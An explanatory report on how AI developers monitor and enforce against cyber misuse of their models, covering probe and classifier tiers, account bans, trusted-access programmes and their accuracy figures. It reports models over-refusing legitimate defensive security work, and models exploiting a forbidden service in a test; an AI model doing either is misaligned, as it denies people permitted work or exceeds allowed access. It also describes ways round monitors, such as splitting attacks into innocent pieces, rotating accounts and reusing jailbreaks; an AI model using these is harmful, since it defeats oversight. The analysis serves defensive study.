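Anthropic's initial design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Testers then found attacks in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together while the model is writing the answer. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

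In the version that Cunningham and colleagues describe for Claude Sonnet 4.5, monitoring with a linear probe takes about 3.5% of the computing power of the original pair of classifiers. The probe reads the model's activations in every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the second classifier. Anthropic includes the probe's score because the mistakes of a probe and a text classifier tend to overlap less than those of two text classifiers.

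Anthropic's probe has to classify an exchange before the answer is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmless exchange and a dangerous one may open with the same innocent paragraph, so ordinary training would teach the probe to score that paragraph as partly dangerous. Anthropic's training method instead gives the most weight to the passages that the probe scores as most likely to be dangerous. The probe can then score the opening as harmless and raise its score when dangerous content appears. It also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, because one false spike could otherwise cut off a legitimate answer.

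For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic as a shadow deployment, meaning that the system did not act on its verdicts. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic on to the next stage, and the combined score flagged 0.05% of queries. The original classifiers had refused 0.38% of real traffic.

The low figure may not apply to cybersecurity, because the classifiers in this trial screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Far more people have innocent reasons to ask about software flaws than about nerve agents. The Google probe's 0.7% on ordinary coding requests is probably a better guide to what a single low-compute cyber monitor can achieve, even though it comes from a test set rather than a trial on all traffic.

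The three companies also differ in what their first check can decide on its own. OpenAI's topical classifier can clear an exchange only if it classifies the exchange as unrelated to security. Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange on any subject if it looks safe, but can't block one alone. In Google's experiments, the probe could clear or block an exchange alone, and the larger model decided only the doubtful cases.

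### How accurate are OpenAI's monitors?

OpenAI has published recall figures for the cyber monitors of two generations of models, and precision figures for the earlier one.

| Monitor | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, topical classifier | Sample resembling ordinary traffic | Over 90% | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, reasoner on prompts | Deliberately hard cases | 77.8% | 37.1% |
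| GPT-5.3-Codex, reasoner on responses | Deliberately hard cases | 88.8% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.6, both tiers on prompts | Challenging mixed set | 74.9% | – |
| GPT-5.6, both tiers on responses | Challenging mixed set | 79.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6, both tiers overall | Challenging mixed set | 80.6% | – |

OpenAI chose the topical classifier's threshold so that the classifier would recognize at least 90% of cybersecurity content, dangerous or not, and used machine-made labels to check this.

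Cybersecurity experts labelled the reasoner's test cases by hand. The test included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use, so recall on more straightforward dangerous requests is probably higher than 77.8%.

The precision figures are harder to interpret. On this test, 63 of every 100 flagged prompts were neither high-risk dual use nor harmful actions. The borderline cases lower precision because they are easy to misclassify, but having many dangerous examples in the test set raises it. With 77.8% recall and 37.1% precision, the reasoner raised about 1.3 false alarms for every dangerous prompt in the test, so dangerous prompts made up at most 43% of the set. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 26% for the responses. Even a share well below those ceilings would be far above what a developer should expect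 in ordinary traffic.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested both tiers together on difficult cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples. It used a different test set for GPT-5.3-Codex, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show whether the monitor improved. Cybersecurity seems harder to monitor than biology, where the same system reached 94.8% overall.

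The overall cyber figure of 80.6% is only slightly higher than the 79.8% for responses. If an exchange counts as caught when the monitor flags either the prompt or the response, and the two checks failed independently, their combined recall would be about 95%. The checks probably fail on many of the same exchanges, where both the prompt and the response mislead the monitor.

### Illustration: two tiers in series lose recall

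The GPT-5.3-Codex figures can illustrate what happens when an exchange has to pass through one check to reach the next. Suppose 1,000 dangerous prompts arrive. A topical classifier with 90% recall passes 900 of them to the reasoner, and a reasoner with 77.8% recall flags 700 of those:

0.90 × 0.778 ≈ 0.70

The whole system catches about 70%, which is less than either tier's own score, because the 100 prompts that the topical classifier missed never reach the reasoner.

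This figure is a calculation from two different test sets, not a measurement of OpenAI's system. The 90% refers to cybersecurity content in general, but a cleverly disguised request for an exploit may be harder to recognize as cybersecurity than a blunt one. The multiplication also assumes that the two tiers fail independently. If the reasoner would also have missed every prompt that the topical classifier missed, the total would stay at 77.8%. If the reasoner would have caught all of them, the total would fall to 67.8%.

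These losses explain why developers set the first check to flag generously. Anthropic, for example, chose a first-stage threshold that would flag the vast majority of its red-team examples. A false alarm only gives the second stage more to check, but the second stage can't correct a miss because it never receives the exchange.

### Illustration: when harm is rare, most flags are wrong

An earlier example had one dangerous session in every hundred. In this hypothetical one, 100 sessions in a million are dangerous, and the monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

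The monitor flags 90 of the 100 dangerous sessions. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Its precision is

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

so more than 99 of every 100 flags point at a harmless session. Better recall would hardly help. A monitor that caught all 100 dangerous sessions would still be right only 1% of the time. Fewer false alarms make a much greater difference:

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Precision |
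|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

This is why Kramár and colleagues count false alarms on ordinary traffic so heavily. When they set a probe's threshold, they give one percentage point of false alarms the same weight as ten points of missed attacks. In the example, one point of false alarms is about 10,000 sessions and ten points of missed attacks is ten sessions, so the weighting would still treat one missed attack as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

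A second tier lowers recall but improves precision. Suppose a reasoner examines the 10,089 flagged sessions, confirms 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves 72 correct flags and 500 mistaken ones, raising precision to nearly 13%. If a human reviewer needs ten minutes per session, the workload falls from about 1,680 hours to 95. Reviewers could handle that, but about seven in eight of the sessions they checked would still be harmless.

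### Why a flag rarely leads straight to a ban

If the monitor in the first calculation banned every user it flagged, it would ban 111 people with harmless sessions for each dangerous one. This would be worthwhile only if stopping one dangerous user did more good than 111 wrongful bans did harm. That could be true if the dangerous user were about to shut down a power station. But a persistent attacker may be able to get around the ban by opening another account, and an honest consultant who is wrongly banned might lose a tool she needs to earn a living.

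Milder responses need less certainty. A pause of a few seconds does so little harm that a system can use it on very weak evidence. Rerouting somewhat lowers the quality of the answer, and blocking denies the user one answer, which she may be able to get by rephrasing or trying another model. These responses also take effect during the exchange, whereas a careful decision about an account takes time. A developer can act at once on a flag that is probably wrong if the action is easy to undo, and then look for stronger evidence before doing anything lasting.

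Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, long-running agent tasks and jobs with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Some of these interruptions come from separate monitors that check for unauthorized behaviour by the model itself.

Waiting for several flags before acting on an account doesn't reliably rule out mistakes, because the flags on an account aren't independent. If they were, and a harmless session had a 1% chance of a mistaken flag, three in a row would be a one-in-a-million event. But a penetration tester sets off the same alarm every day because she does the same work every day, so a long run of flags may only reflect her job.

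## What happens to an account that keeps being flagged?

A penetration tester and an attacker can collect the same number of flags, so the number alone isn't enough to decide what to do about either account. Account enforcement is meant to tell them apart using the account's record as well as the latest exchange. This can take days or weeks, while a monitor takes seconds.

### From a flag to a ban

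OpenAI introduced a strike system with GPT-5.3-Codex. When the safety reasoner flagged a session, a deeper automated analysis estimated how much real-world harm the account's activity could do and what its user seemed to intend. Human experts reviewed some high-risk cases. In September, OpenAI described much the same process for Astra, in which an account that crosses a set risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer.

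Potential harm and intent don't always go together. A teenager who wants to break into a classmate's email means to do wrong but can't do much damage. An engineer whose agent searches a power-station controller for unknown flaws could do enormous damage, but she may work for the manufacturer. OpenAI can act against the teenager immediately, even if the harm is small. It may also act against dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. Its examples include repeated attempts to chain exploits together or to run vulnerability research at scale. That seems a fair test for someone who keeps rephrasing a blocked request, but it is a hard one for the engineer, whose job consists of such attempts.

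OpenAI's mildest response is a warning. It can also monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or withdraw the most advanced cyber capabilities. In the most worrying cases, it suspends or bans the account. These steps don't have to happen in order, because the response depends on the product and the circumstances. In December 2025, OpenAI listed legal requirements, severity and repeat behaviour among the factors it considers. For customers who use its cyber models through the API, OpenAI may limit access temporarily while it reviews the activity.

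Other developers also match the response to the severity of the threat, up to calling in law enforcement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). The Forum considers people better than software at judging ambiguous cases, at least for now. But human review is slow and requires employees to read users' conversations. Companies therefore reserve it for a small share of cases, and automated systems largely determine which ones.

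### One account with thousands of users

Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's product. A firm that sells a coding assistant might send the requests of 10,000 programmers through one account. If one of those programmers starts attacking banks, banning the account would also cut off the other 9,999.

The safety identifier is meant to prevent this. It is a code that the firm attaches to each request, and it stays the same for each user. OpenAI advises firms to make it by hashing the user's email address or internal user number, which produces a string of characters that doesn't openly show who the user is. OpenAI can then see that the same user keeps asking for exploits, but it doesn't learn the user's name. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the identifier partly because it helps the firm itself respond to abuse faster.

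OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how OpenAI handles risky requests in biology and chemistry. If an organization repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organization loses access to the model. If the organization supplies user identifiers, OpenAI can instead delay one user's answers while it runs extra checks, or block that user if it is confident of a violation. OpenAI's system cards describe the same use of identifiers for cyber activity but give no timetable.

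Blocking a user effectively depends largely on the firm, because identifiers are optional and the firm assigns them. If a blocked user can open a new account with the firm, she gets a new identifier and a clean record, so OpenAI asks firms to prevent this. The firm must also send the same identifier separately through each of OpenAI's interfaces, or one person will look like several. Mistakes are hard to undo, since OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier. The firm could presumably give a wrongly blocked customer a new one, but someone trying to evade a block would want the same thing. The whole organization can still lose access after repeated violations.

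Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta receive such codes, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, a guide for firms that reach several developers' models through one service.

### Attacks in harmless-looking pieces

An account's history matters most when no single request looks dangerous. Someone who splits a campaign into routine administrative questions may never trigger a monitor that checks each conversation separately.

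*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this problem. The test requires questions that a capable model could answer but would refuse, and that a weaker model without safeguards couldn't answer. If the weaker model could answer them, an attacker would have no reason to use the guarded one.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions. They also made 15 cybersecurity questions.

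In the simulated attack, the weak model split a forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones, the capable model answered those, and the weak model worked out the final answer from the replies. GPT-5 refused nearly all of the biology questions when asked directly and got 1.3% right. Splitting the questions raised this to 50.6%, compared with 18.7% for the best conventional jailbreak. The questions were multiple choice with four options, so guessing would get about 25% right, and the real gain in knowledge was smaller than the jump from 1.3% suggests.

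Attackers gained less on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them to begin with. This result is weak evidence because it rests on only 15 questions. The benchmark is more informative about how splitting gets around refusals in general than about how much it would help someone attack a computer network.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether monitors could recognize the pieces. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen dangerous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored only 0.60 on single pieces. Training on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76, compared with 0.89 for ordinary jailbreaks.

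Next, the researchers gave the monitor a memory for each user. Storing only the most recent prompts worked if many of them were harmful, but failed if the attacker also sent a lot of harmless ones. The researchers instead kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a history of 10 to 400, and used a language model to judge whether together they showed misuse. With this memory, the AUC of Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The specially trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so memory seems to help much more if the model can relate the stored prompts to one another.

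Even with the better memory, large numbers of harmless prompts raised the false-positive rate considerably. The simulated users also differed from real ones. The harmless users in the test also sent pieces of hazardous-knowledge questions, though only ones that capable models readily answer, which made them harder to tell from attackers than people who ask about recipes. But real attackers are much rarer than the simulated ones, which would lower the monitor's precision.

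Splitting a task into more pieces gave better answers in the experiments and made each piece look more innocent, but it also leaves a longer trail for a monitor that keeps a record of earlier requests. That trail is only useful if the company can tie it to one person. Brown and colleagues assume a stable identity. They acknowledge that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts, but argue that opening accounts takes effort and payment details, and that the rotation may itself look unusual. They also point out that Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign built from plausible-looking requests partly by finding and banning the accounts involved.

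### What changes for a higher-risk account

With Astra, the monitors still check each exchange, but the account's record also affects how strictly the safeguards treat it.

OpenAI has expanded the context its monitors use for accounts it considers higher risk, as part of a wider effort to detect misuse across conversations. In the earlier example, an intruder spreads three routine questions over more than a week. A monitor that checks only the last question finds nothing unusual, but if it checks all three together, it might detect that the user seems to be exploring a network she doesn't know. OpenAI doesn't disclose how far back this context goes or how many campaigns split across conversations the monitors catch in tests.

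Astra also applies its stricter refusals to these accounts. This works well alongside monitoring, because the refusals deny a suspected attacker the harmless-looking pieces of an attack while the monitors gather evidence about what she is assembling.

Limiting extra scrutiny and extra refusals to suspicious accounts spares most users, but it can miss attackers whose accounts don't look suspicious. A patient attacker whose every request counts as low-risk dual use might never cross the threshold, so nobody would review the account's history as a whole. An attacker who steals an established account may inherit its good record, and OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities in its threat model for Astra.

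A mistaken classification could also reinforce itself. If the monitors are more sensitive to a wrongly suspected defender, they will probably flag her more often, and the new flags may look like confirmation. Including her earlier conversations in the review could help her, though, if they show her maintaining the system she is now testing.

### Illustration: what a ban does to repeated attempts

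Suppose an attacker keeps trying to get one piece of forbidden help. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success and, independently, a 20% chance of being flagged. The company bans the account at the third flag. A success counts even if it comes on the attempt that triggers the ban.

Without a ban, an attacker who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

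With the ban, the number of attempts depends on luck, and averages 15. Let *q* be the chance of reaching the next flag without any success. The next attempt may fail and raise a flag, with probability 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. Or it may fail without a flag, with probability 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, and leave the attacker where she started. So

*q* = 0.198 + 0.792*q*, which gives *q* ≈ 0.952

She is banned without a success only if she goes through three such stretches, and the chance of that is 0.952³ ≈ 0.86. Her chance of at least one success is therefore about 14%.

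| Arrangement | At least one success | At least two successes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 200 attempts, no ban | 87% | 60% |
| One account, ban at the third flag | 14% | 1% |
| Five accounts in turn, same rule | 52% | 17% |

The last column matters because a large campaign needs many pieces of help. A ban cuts the chance of a single success to about a sixth and the chance of two successes to about a fiftieth. This supports OpenAI's decision to judge risk by campaign, since enforcement works better the longer an attacker has to keep going.

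An attacker can undo much of the effect of bans by opening new accounts. With five accounts used in turn, she is more likely than not to succeed at least once, and with 14 she does as well as if there were no bans. Identity checks help by making each new account harder to get, but they can fail. In February, OpenAI's list of remaining risks included failures by its identity-checking contractor and the return of banned users under new identities.

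These assumptions probably make the ban look more effective than it is. An attacker who has found a working jailbreak can reuse it, so her second success may come much more easily than her first. A prompt that gets past the model may also get past the monitor, so successful attempts may be the least likely to be flagged. The result is also sensitive to the monitor's recall. If the monitor flagged only 5% of attempts, a single account would have a 42% chance of success.

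The company could ban at the first flag, which would lower that chance from 14% to 5% under the original assumptions. But if an honest user has a 1% chance of a mistaken flag in each session, then over 100 sessions she has a 63% chance of at least one flag and an 8% chance of three or more. If strikes never expire, an honest user who keeps working will eventually reach any fixed limit.

### Investigators, other companies and missing records

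Automated review starts from an account that has been flagged. Threat-intelligence staff, who study particular groups of attackers and how they operate, can also start from the servers or tools a group is known to use. They can search for accounts that mention them, including accounts that never reached a threshold. OpenAI's monitors pass possible signs of advanced threats to these staff for deeper investigation.

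An attacker banned by one company can try another. OpenAI works with its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum on shared threat models and good practice, and the Forum lists information sharing and early-warning systems among the measures that help others defend themselves. Knowing how a group operates can help a second company recognize it. Sharing that knowledge is different from sharing a list of banned customers, which would stop more people from switching to another company but would also spread one company's mistaken bans to all the others.

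Investigators can only search records that a company has kept. The Forum values stored logs because they reveal patterns that real-time monitors missed, but it acknowledges that many users don't want a company to keep their conversations. OpenAI doesn't store prompts or answers for some customers, an arrangement called Zero Data Retention. A memory like the one Brown and colleagues tested would conflict with this arrangement because it keeps the prompts themselves.

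Because of technical choices, some requests to Astra also arrive with nothing that links them to earlier ones in the same conversation. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorized behaviour by the model still checks these requests, but it can't join them into a complete sequence or pause the conversation automatically. The missing links would presumably also hinder a search for a campaign split into pieces.

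### Wrongful bans and appeals

OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" for a field with so much dual-use work. On its forum, some users say OpenAI acted against them by mistake. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a user reports that OpenAI deactivated a paid account on 21 June 2026 for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal. The user says their team had been scanning its own app for vulnerabilities. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, another user, horiyuko157, disputes a warning that followed ordinary work on web pages.

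Nobody outside OpenAI can check these users' reports, and a real attacker could write the same post. The reports show what a mistake looks like to the person affected, who may not know which action caused it, but they don't show how often mistakes happen. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer called sergeykomlev asks OpenAI to give reasons with its warnings so that honest users can change what they do. But a precise reason would also teach an attacker which requests to avoid. A general category, such as "large-scale scanning", might be enough for the honest user while telling an attacker less.

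A user who thinks a warning or ban is wrong can appeal through a link in the email or an online form. OpenAI directs users whose legitimate work is repeatedly blocked to its support staff, and warns that the thumbs-down button under an answer doesn't immediately lift checks on an account. An appeal is a safeguard only if it brings in new evidence or a fresh judgement. A reviewer who sees the same flagged prompts and no proof of who owns the target has no more information than the system that flagged them. Trusted access lets defenders supply that proof before their work is flagged.

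OpenAI publishes the kinds of action it takes and some accuracy figures for its monitors. Its system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra don't include the number of strikes that leads to a ban, the number of accounts warned or banned for cyber activity, or the share of appeals that succeed. Keeping the thresholds secret makes sense because attackers could exploit them, but that is a weaker reason to withhold totals. The number of bans alone would be hard to interpret, since either more attackers or more mistakes could raise it. Much better measures of whether enforcement works would be the share of bans reversed on appeal, the usual time between a first flag and a ban, and the number of banned users who came back.

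## Who gets the capabilities that the stack withholds from others?

A provider may flag an account for weeks before banning it, but a model can refuse a defender's first request. If she is trying to remove an intruder from a network, even a short delay can let the intruder do more damage.

### What refusals cost defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend working computer systems while professionals try to break in. All the requests were legitimate under the contest's rules, though some would look alarming to anyone who saw only the text. For example, one student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network.

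The three models, all from 2024, were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusal rates varied more between tasks than between models.

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---:|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
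| Log analysis | 0% |
| All requests | 12.2% |

System hardening means changing a system's settings to make it more difficult to break into. The highest refusal rate was therefore for some of the most clearly defensive work.

Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with a program that searched the answers for telltale phrases. They checked it on 200 answers, half of which the program had counted as refusals. Human reviewers counted only 35% of the 200 as refusals, so the researchers call their rates upper bounds. Their agreement figures imply that 35 of the program's 100 refusals weren't refusals and that it missed five real ones among the other 100 answers. Refusals were much rarer in the full data set than in this sample, so the misses matter more there. If the same error rates hold, the two kinds of error roughly cancel out and the true overall rate is still about 12%.

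The rates for single tasks could be even less accurate. For example, the program counts any answer containing "potentially malicious" as a refusal, but a helpful answer about a suspicious file may well contain those words.

The paper doesn't report whether teams that met more refusals did worse in the contest. A student can at least rephrase a refused request or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry more about automated defenders. An agent that has to analyse malware and then harden the infected machine could fail at either step and still report that it had finished.

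Newer models may refuse different things, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

### Why claiming permission doesn't help

Some students told the models that they had permission, for example by writing that they were on the "blue team", the defending side. The models refused 21.8% of requests that included such a claim, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Among requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50% of those with a claim of permission and 28.7% of those without one. The 50% figure is very weak evidence, because the published percentages imply that it is based on only about ten requests.

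The students who mentioned permission may have been asking for riskier help. To test this, the researchers removed the claims of permission from the refused requests and resent them, which lowered the group's refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. But because they resent only refused requests, the rate could fall but not rise. A model whose answers vary between attempts would have accepted some of those requests even with the claims left in. A fairer test would also have resent unchanged copies.

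Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A justification may alert the model to a sensitive subject, or the model may have learned that people who write jailbreaks often pretend to be security researchers. They consider either one a failure of training, because real security teams work with explicit permissions that someone can check.

A claim of permission that a model can't check may still be grounds for suspicion. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 people who ask for a certain kind of help are attackers. Suppose also that 6% of the honest people mention permission, roughly the share in the competition, and that 30% of the attackers do so because it takes no effort. That makes 594 honest claims and 30 false ones, so someone who claims permission has about a 5% chance of being an attacker, compared with 1% for the whole group.

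Suppose that 80% of the honest users and only 2% of the attackers can pass an identity check. That leaves 7,920 honest users and two attackers, so a user who has passed has about a one in 4,000 chance of being an attacker. These invented numbers illustrate how an identity check can be useful when a written claim isn't, because faking an identity takes work and may fail.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

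OpenAI began offering such checks on 5 February 2026, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had often hindered good-faith work. Its pilot programme let trusted users do more high-risk cyber work, and security researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only scheme. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive use of its models.

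Trusted users still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, which forbade stealing data, creating or spreading malware, and destructive or unauthorized testing.

OpenAI described three levels of access for GPT-5.5. The ordinary model had the standard safeguards. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber had more precise safeguards for verified defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a patch works. The most permissive level was a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was for specialised jobs such as authorised penetration testing and came with stronger verification and account-level controls.

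In June, OpenAI began letting approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in the products and services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A hospital without its own security team could therefore benefit from the model through one of these vendors.

On 10 August, OpenAI reorganized the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. It described them in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026):

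- **Daybreak Blue** gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the monitors' usual blocks on cyber requests. OpenAI recommends it as the starting point for most defenders.
- **Daybreak Red** gives access to models that OpenAI trains specially for cybersecurity, for work such as advanced vulnerability research and exploit development. It released a new one, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on the same day.

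Individuals and organizations can both apply. OpenAI verifies their identity, restricts what they may use the models for, and requires legal attestations about matters such as their intended work. It continues to monitor the accounts after removing the blocks, and staff can still investigate what a trusted user does.

Verifying a user's identity doesn't prove that a particular server belongs to them. An identity check can confirm that a consultant works for a security firm, but the firm's clients change every month, and OpenAI would need to know about each contract to be sure that she had permission. OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorized and to enforce those limits with the software's permission settings.

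### How far the boundary moves

OpenAI compared the tiers using a test it calls the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test measures how often a model responds to requests for advanced help, such as chaining exploits together, bypassing a login or gaining more control over a machine than the user should have.

| Access | Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---:|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | 1.5% |
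| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without the monitors' blocks | 2.0% |
| Earlier specialised model | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the monitors' blocks raised the rate by only half a percentage point. Almost all the refusals in this test therefore come from Sol's own safety training, which leaves little for the monitors to block. OpenAI had to train another model to remove those refusals for approved customers.

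Daybreak Blue may still be useful despite the small difference. Its intended uses include malware analysis and incident response, two of the tasks on which the student defenders met the most refusals. Monitors may block much more of that work than the model itself refuses. The completion rate covers only advanced requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence.

One of OpenAI's examples shows that whether a request is answered can depend on the requester's account. The request is for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. Cookies can keep a user logged in to a website, so a thief could use the program to take over the victim's accounts, while a penetration tester could use it to show a client what a thief would gain. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, and the other three configurations in the table refused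 it.

There is no mention of a client or permission in that request, so the missing context has to come from OpenAI's approval of the account. In February, OpenAI had given stealing credentials as an example of a clearly malicious request. Its rules still forbid using such a program on someone else's computer without consent, but under Daybreak Red the model's refusals do much less to enforce them.

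A model that complies with more requests isn't always better at carrying them out. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, which tests turning known flaws into working exploits. On ExploitBench, a harder test of attacks on Chrome's engine for running web programs, Sol did best under the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports. The Next Web singled out the refusal rate as the number that mattered in the August release, and these mixed scores support that reading.

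### What GPT-6 Cyber adds

The next specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, was also clearly more capable. OpenAI trained this version of Astra for security research and released it on 5 November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks, including those Astra did not refuse. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

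kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* gives two comparisons that help separate skill from willingness. On a test of finding flaws in web applications without seeing their code, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra 32%. On RemoteExploitBench, which asks for working exploits against known flaws in widely used server software, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. Astra, running under Daybreak Blue, refused every one. The first result shows a moderate gain in ability, while the second shows how little of Astra's ability a Blue customer can use for this kind of work.

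International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI's results have had only limited independent verification so far. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has provided some outside confirmation of the model's value to defenders. The model found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity, and Mozilla has already released fixes for many of them.

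OpenAI's Daybreak Red tier requires separate approval, according to the company's developer guide, *Daybreak Red*. OpenAI gave its newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Red customers first and planned to open it to the rest of the tier over the following weeks, Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. On the same day, it made GPT-5.6-Cyber available to all Red customers.

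The new model came with several safeguards of its own:

- Monitors check whether the model's actions match what the user has permission to do.
- By default, customers can send automated requests only from networks that OpenAI has approved.
- OpenAI limits requests that could cause severe harm to critical infrastructure or essential services.

The first of these most directly addresses the gap between knowing who a customer is and knowing what she is allowed to test. If a consultant has declared that she is testing one client's web server and the model starts attacking another company's, a monitor can compare the action with the declaration. But a dishonest customer could get around this check by listing a victim's system as her own.

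OpenAI also trained the model itself to stay within these limits. In a test where the model could reach a forbidden service, GPT-6 Cyber exploited it in 0.07% of runs without special safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This training should protect other systems near an honest customer's target, but it doesn't protect someone whose system a dishonest customer has marked as permitted.

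Some requests should remain forbidden even to trusted users. OpenAI and Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tested safeguards in a laboratory with permissive Daybreak Red models. Their requests progressed from mapping a network to extracting sensitive data and operating devices without authorization. A power company might reasonably want to map its own network, so the safeguards have to recognize when requests move beyond legitimate work.

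Anthropic runs a comparable programme, Project Glasswing, which gives vetted users capabilities that its public models might block. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* describes Glasswing as using one model, Claude Mythos Preview, for cyber defence, and contrasts it with Daybreak's several levels. Having several levels lets a company give moderate freedom to many defenders and extensive freedom to a few, but each added level creates another chance of giving someone too little or too much access.

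### When a trusted account goes bad

Trusted access creates a new target for attackers. Someone who steals a Daybreak Red account gets a model that completes 95% of advanced requests instead of 1.5%, and needs no jailbreak. An employee with legitimate access could also misuse it, and an applicant could pass the checks under false pretences.

The size of the programme matters here. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Suppose that each account has a 0.1% chance per year of falling into the wrong hands, independently of the others. With 100 accounts, the chance of losing at least one in a year is about 10%. With 3,000 accounts, it is

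1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The risk of any one account being stolen is unknown, and the consequences would be worse in Red than in Blue. But a company that wants to give thousands of defenders access should expect an account to be stolen eventually, and needs safeguards that limit what the thief can do with it.

Since 1 September, OpenAI has required every individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key, a small physical device the user needs to log in. A thief who tricks her into revealing her password still can't log in without the key. The restriction to approved networks also makes stolen login details of little use from a computer elsewhere.

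Neither measure would stop a dishonest employee, or an intruder who has taken control of the defender's computer and can send requests from the right machine on the right network. In those cases OpenAI depends on its monitors, but misuse is hard to detect because Red customers are there partly to practise advanced attacks. Verification gives OpenAI a real name to pursue afterwards, which should deter some insiders, but it would do little against a foreign intelligence service using a stolen identity.

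Another, slower kind of abuse is distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. Channel NewsAsia mentions OpenAI's warning about groups that try to do this to its models. Answers from a Red account would be especially valuable for this, because they contain the help that the public models refuse to give. If a group succeeded, OpenAI could close its account but would have no control over the copy.

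### Who decides which defenders qualify?

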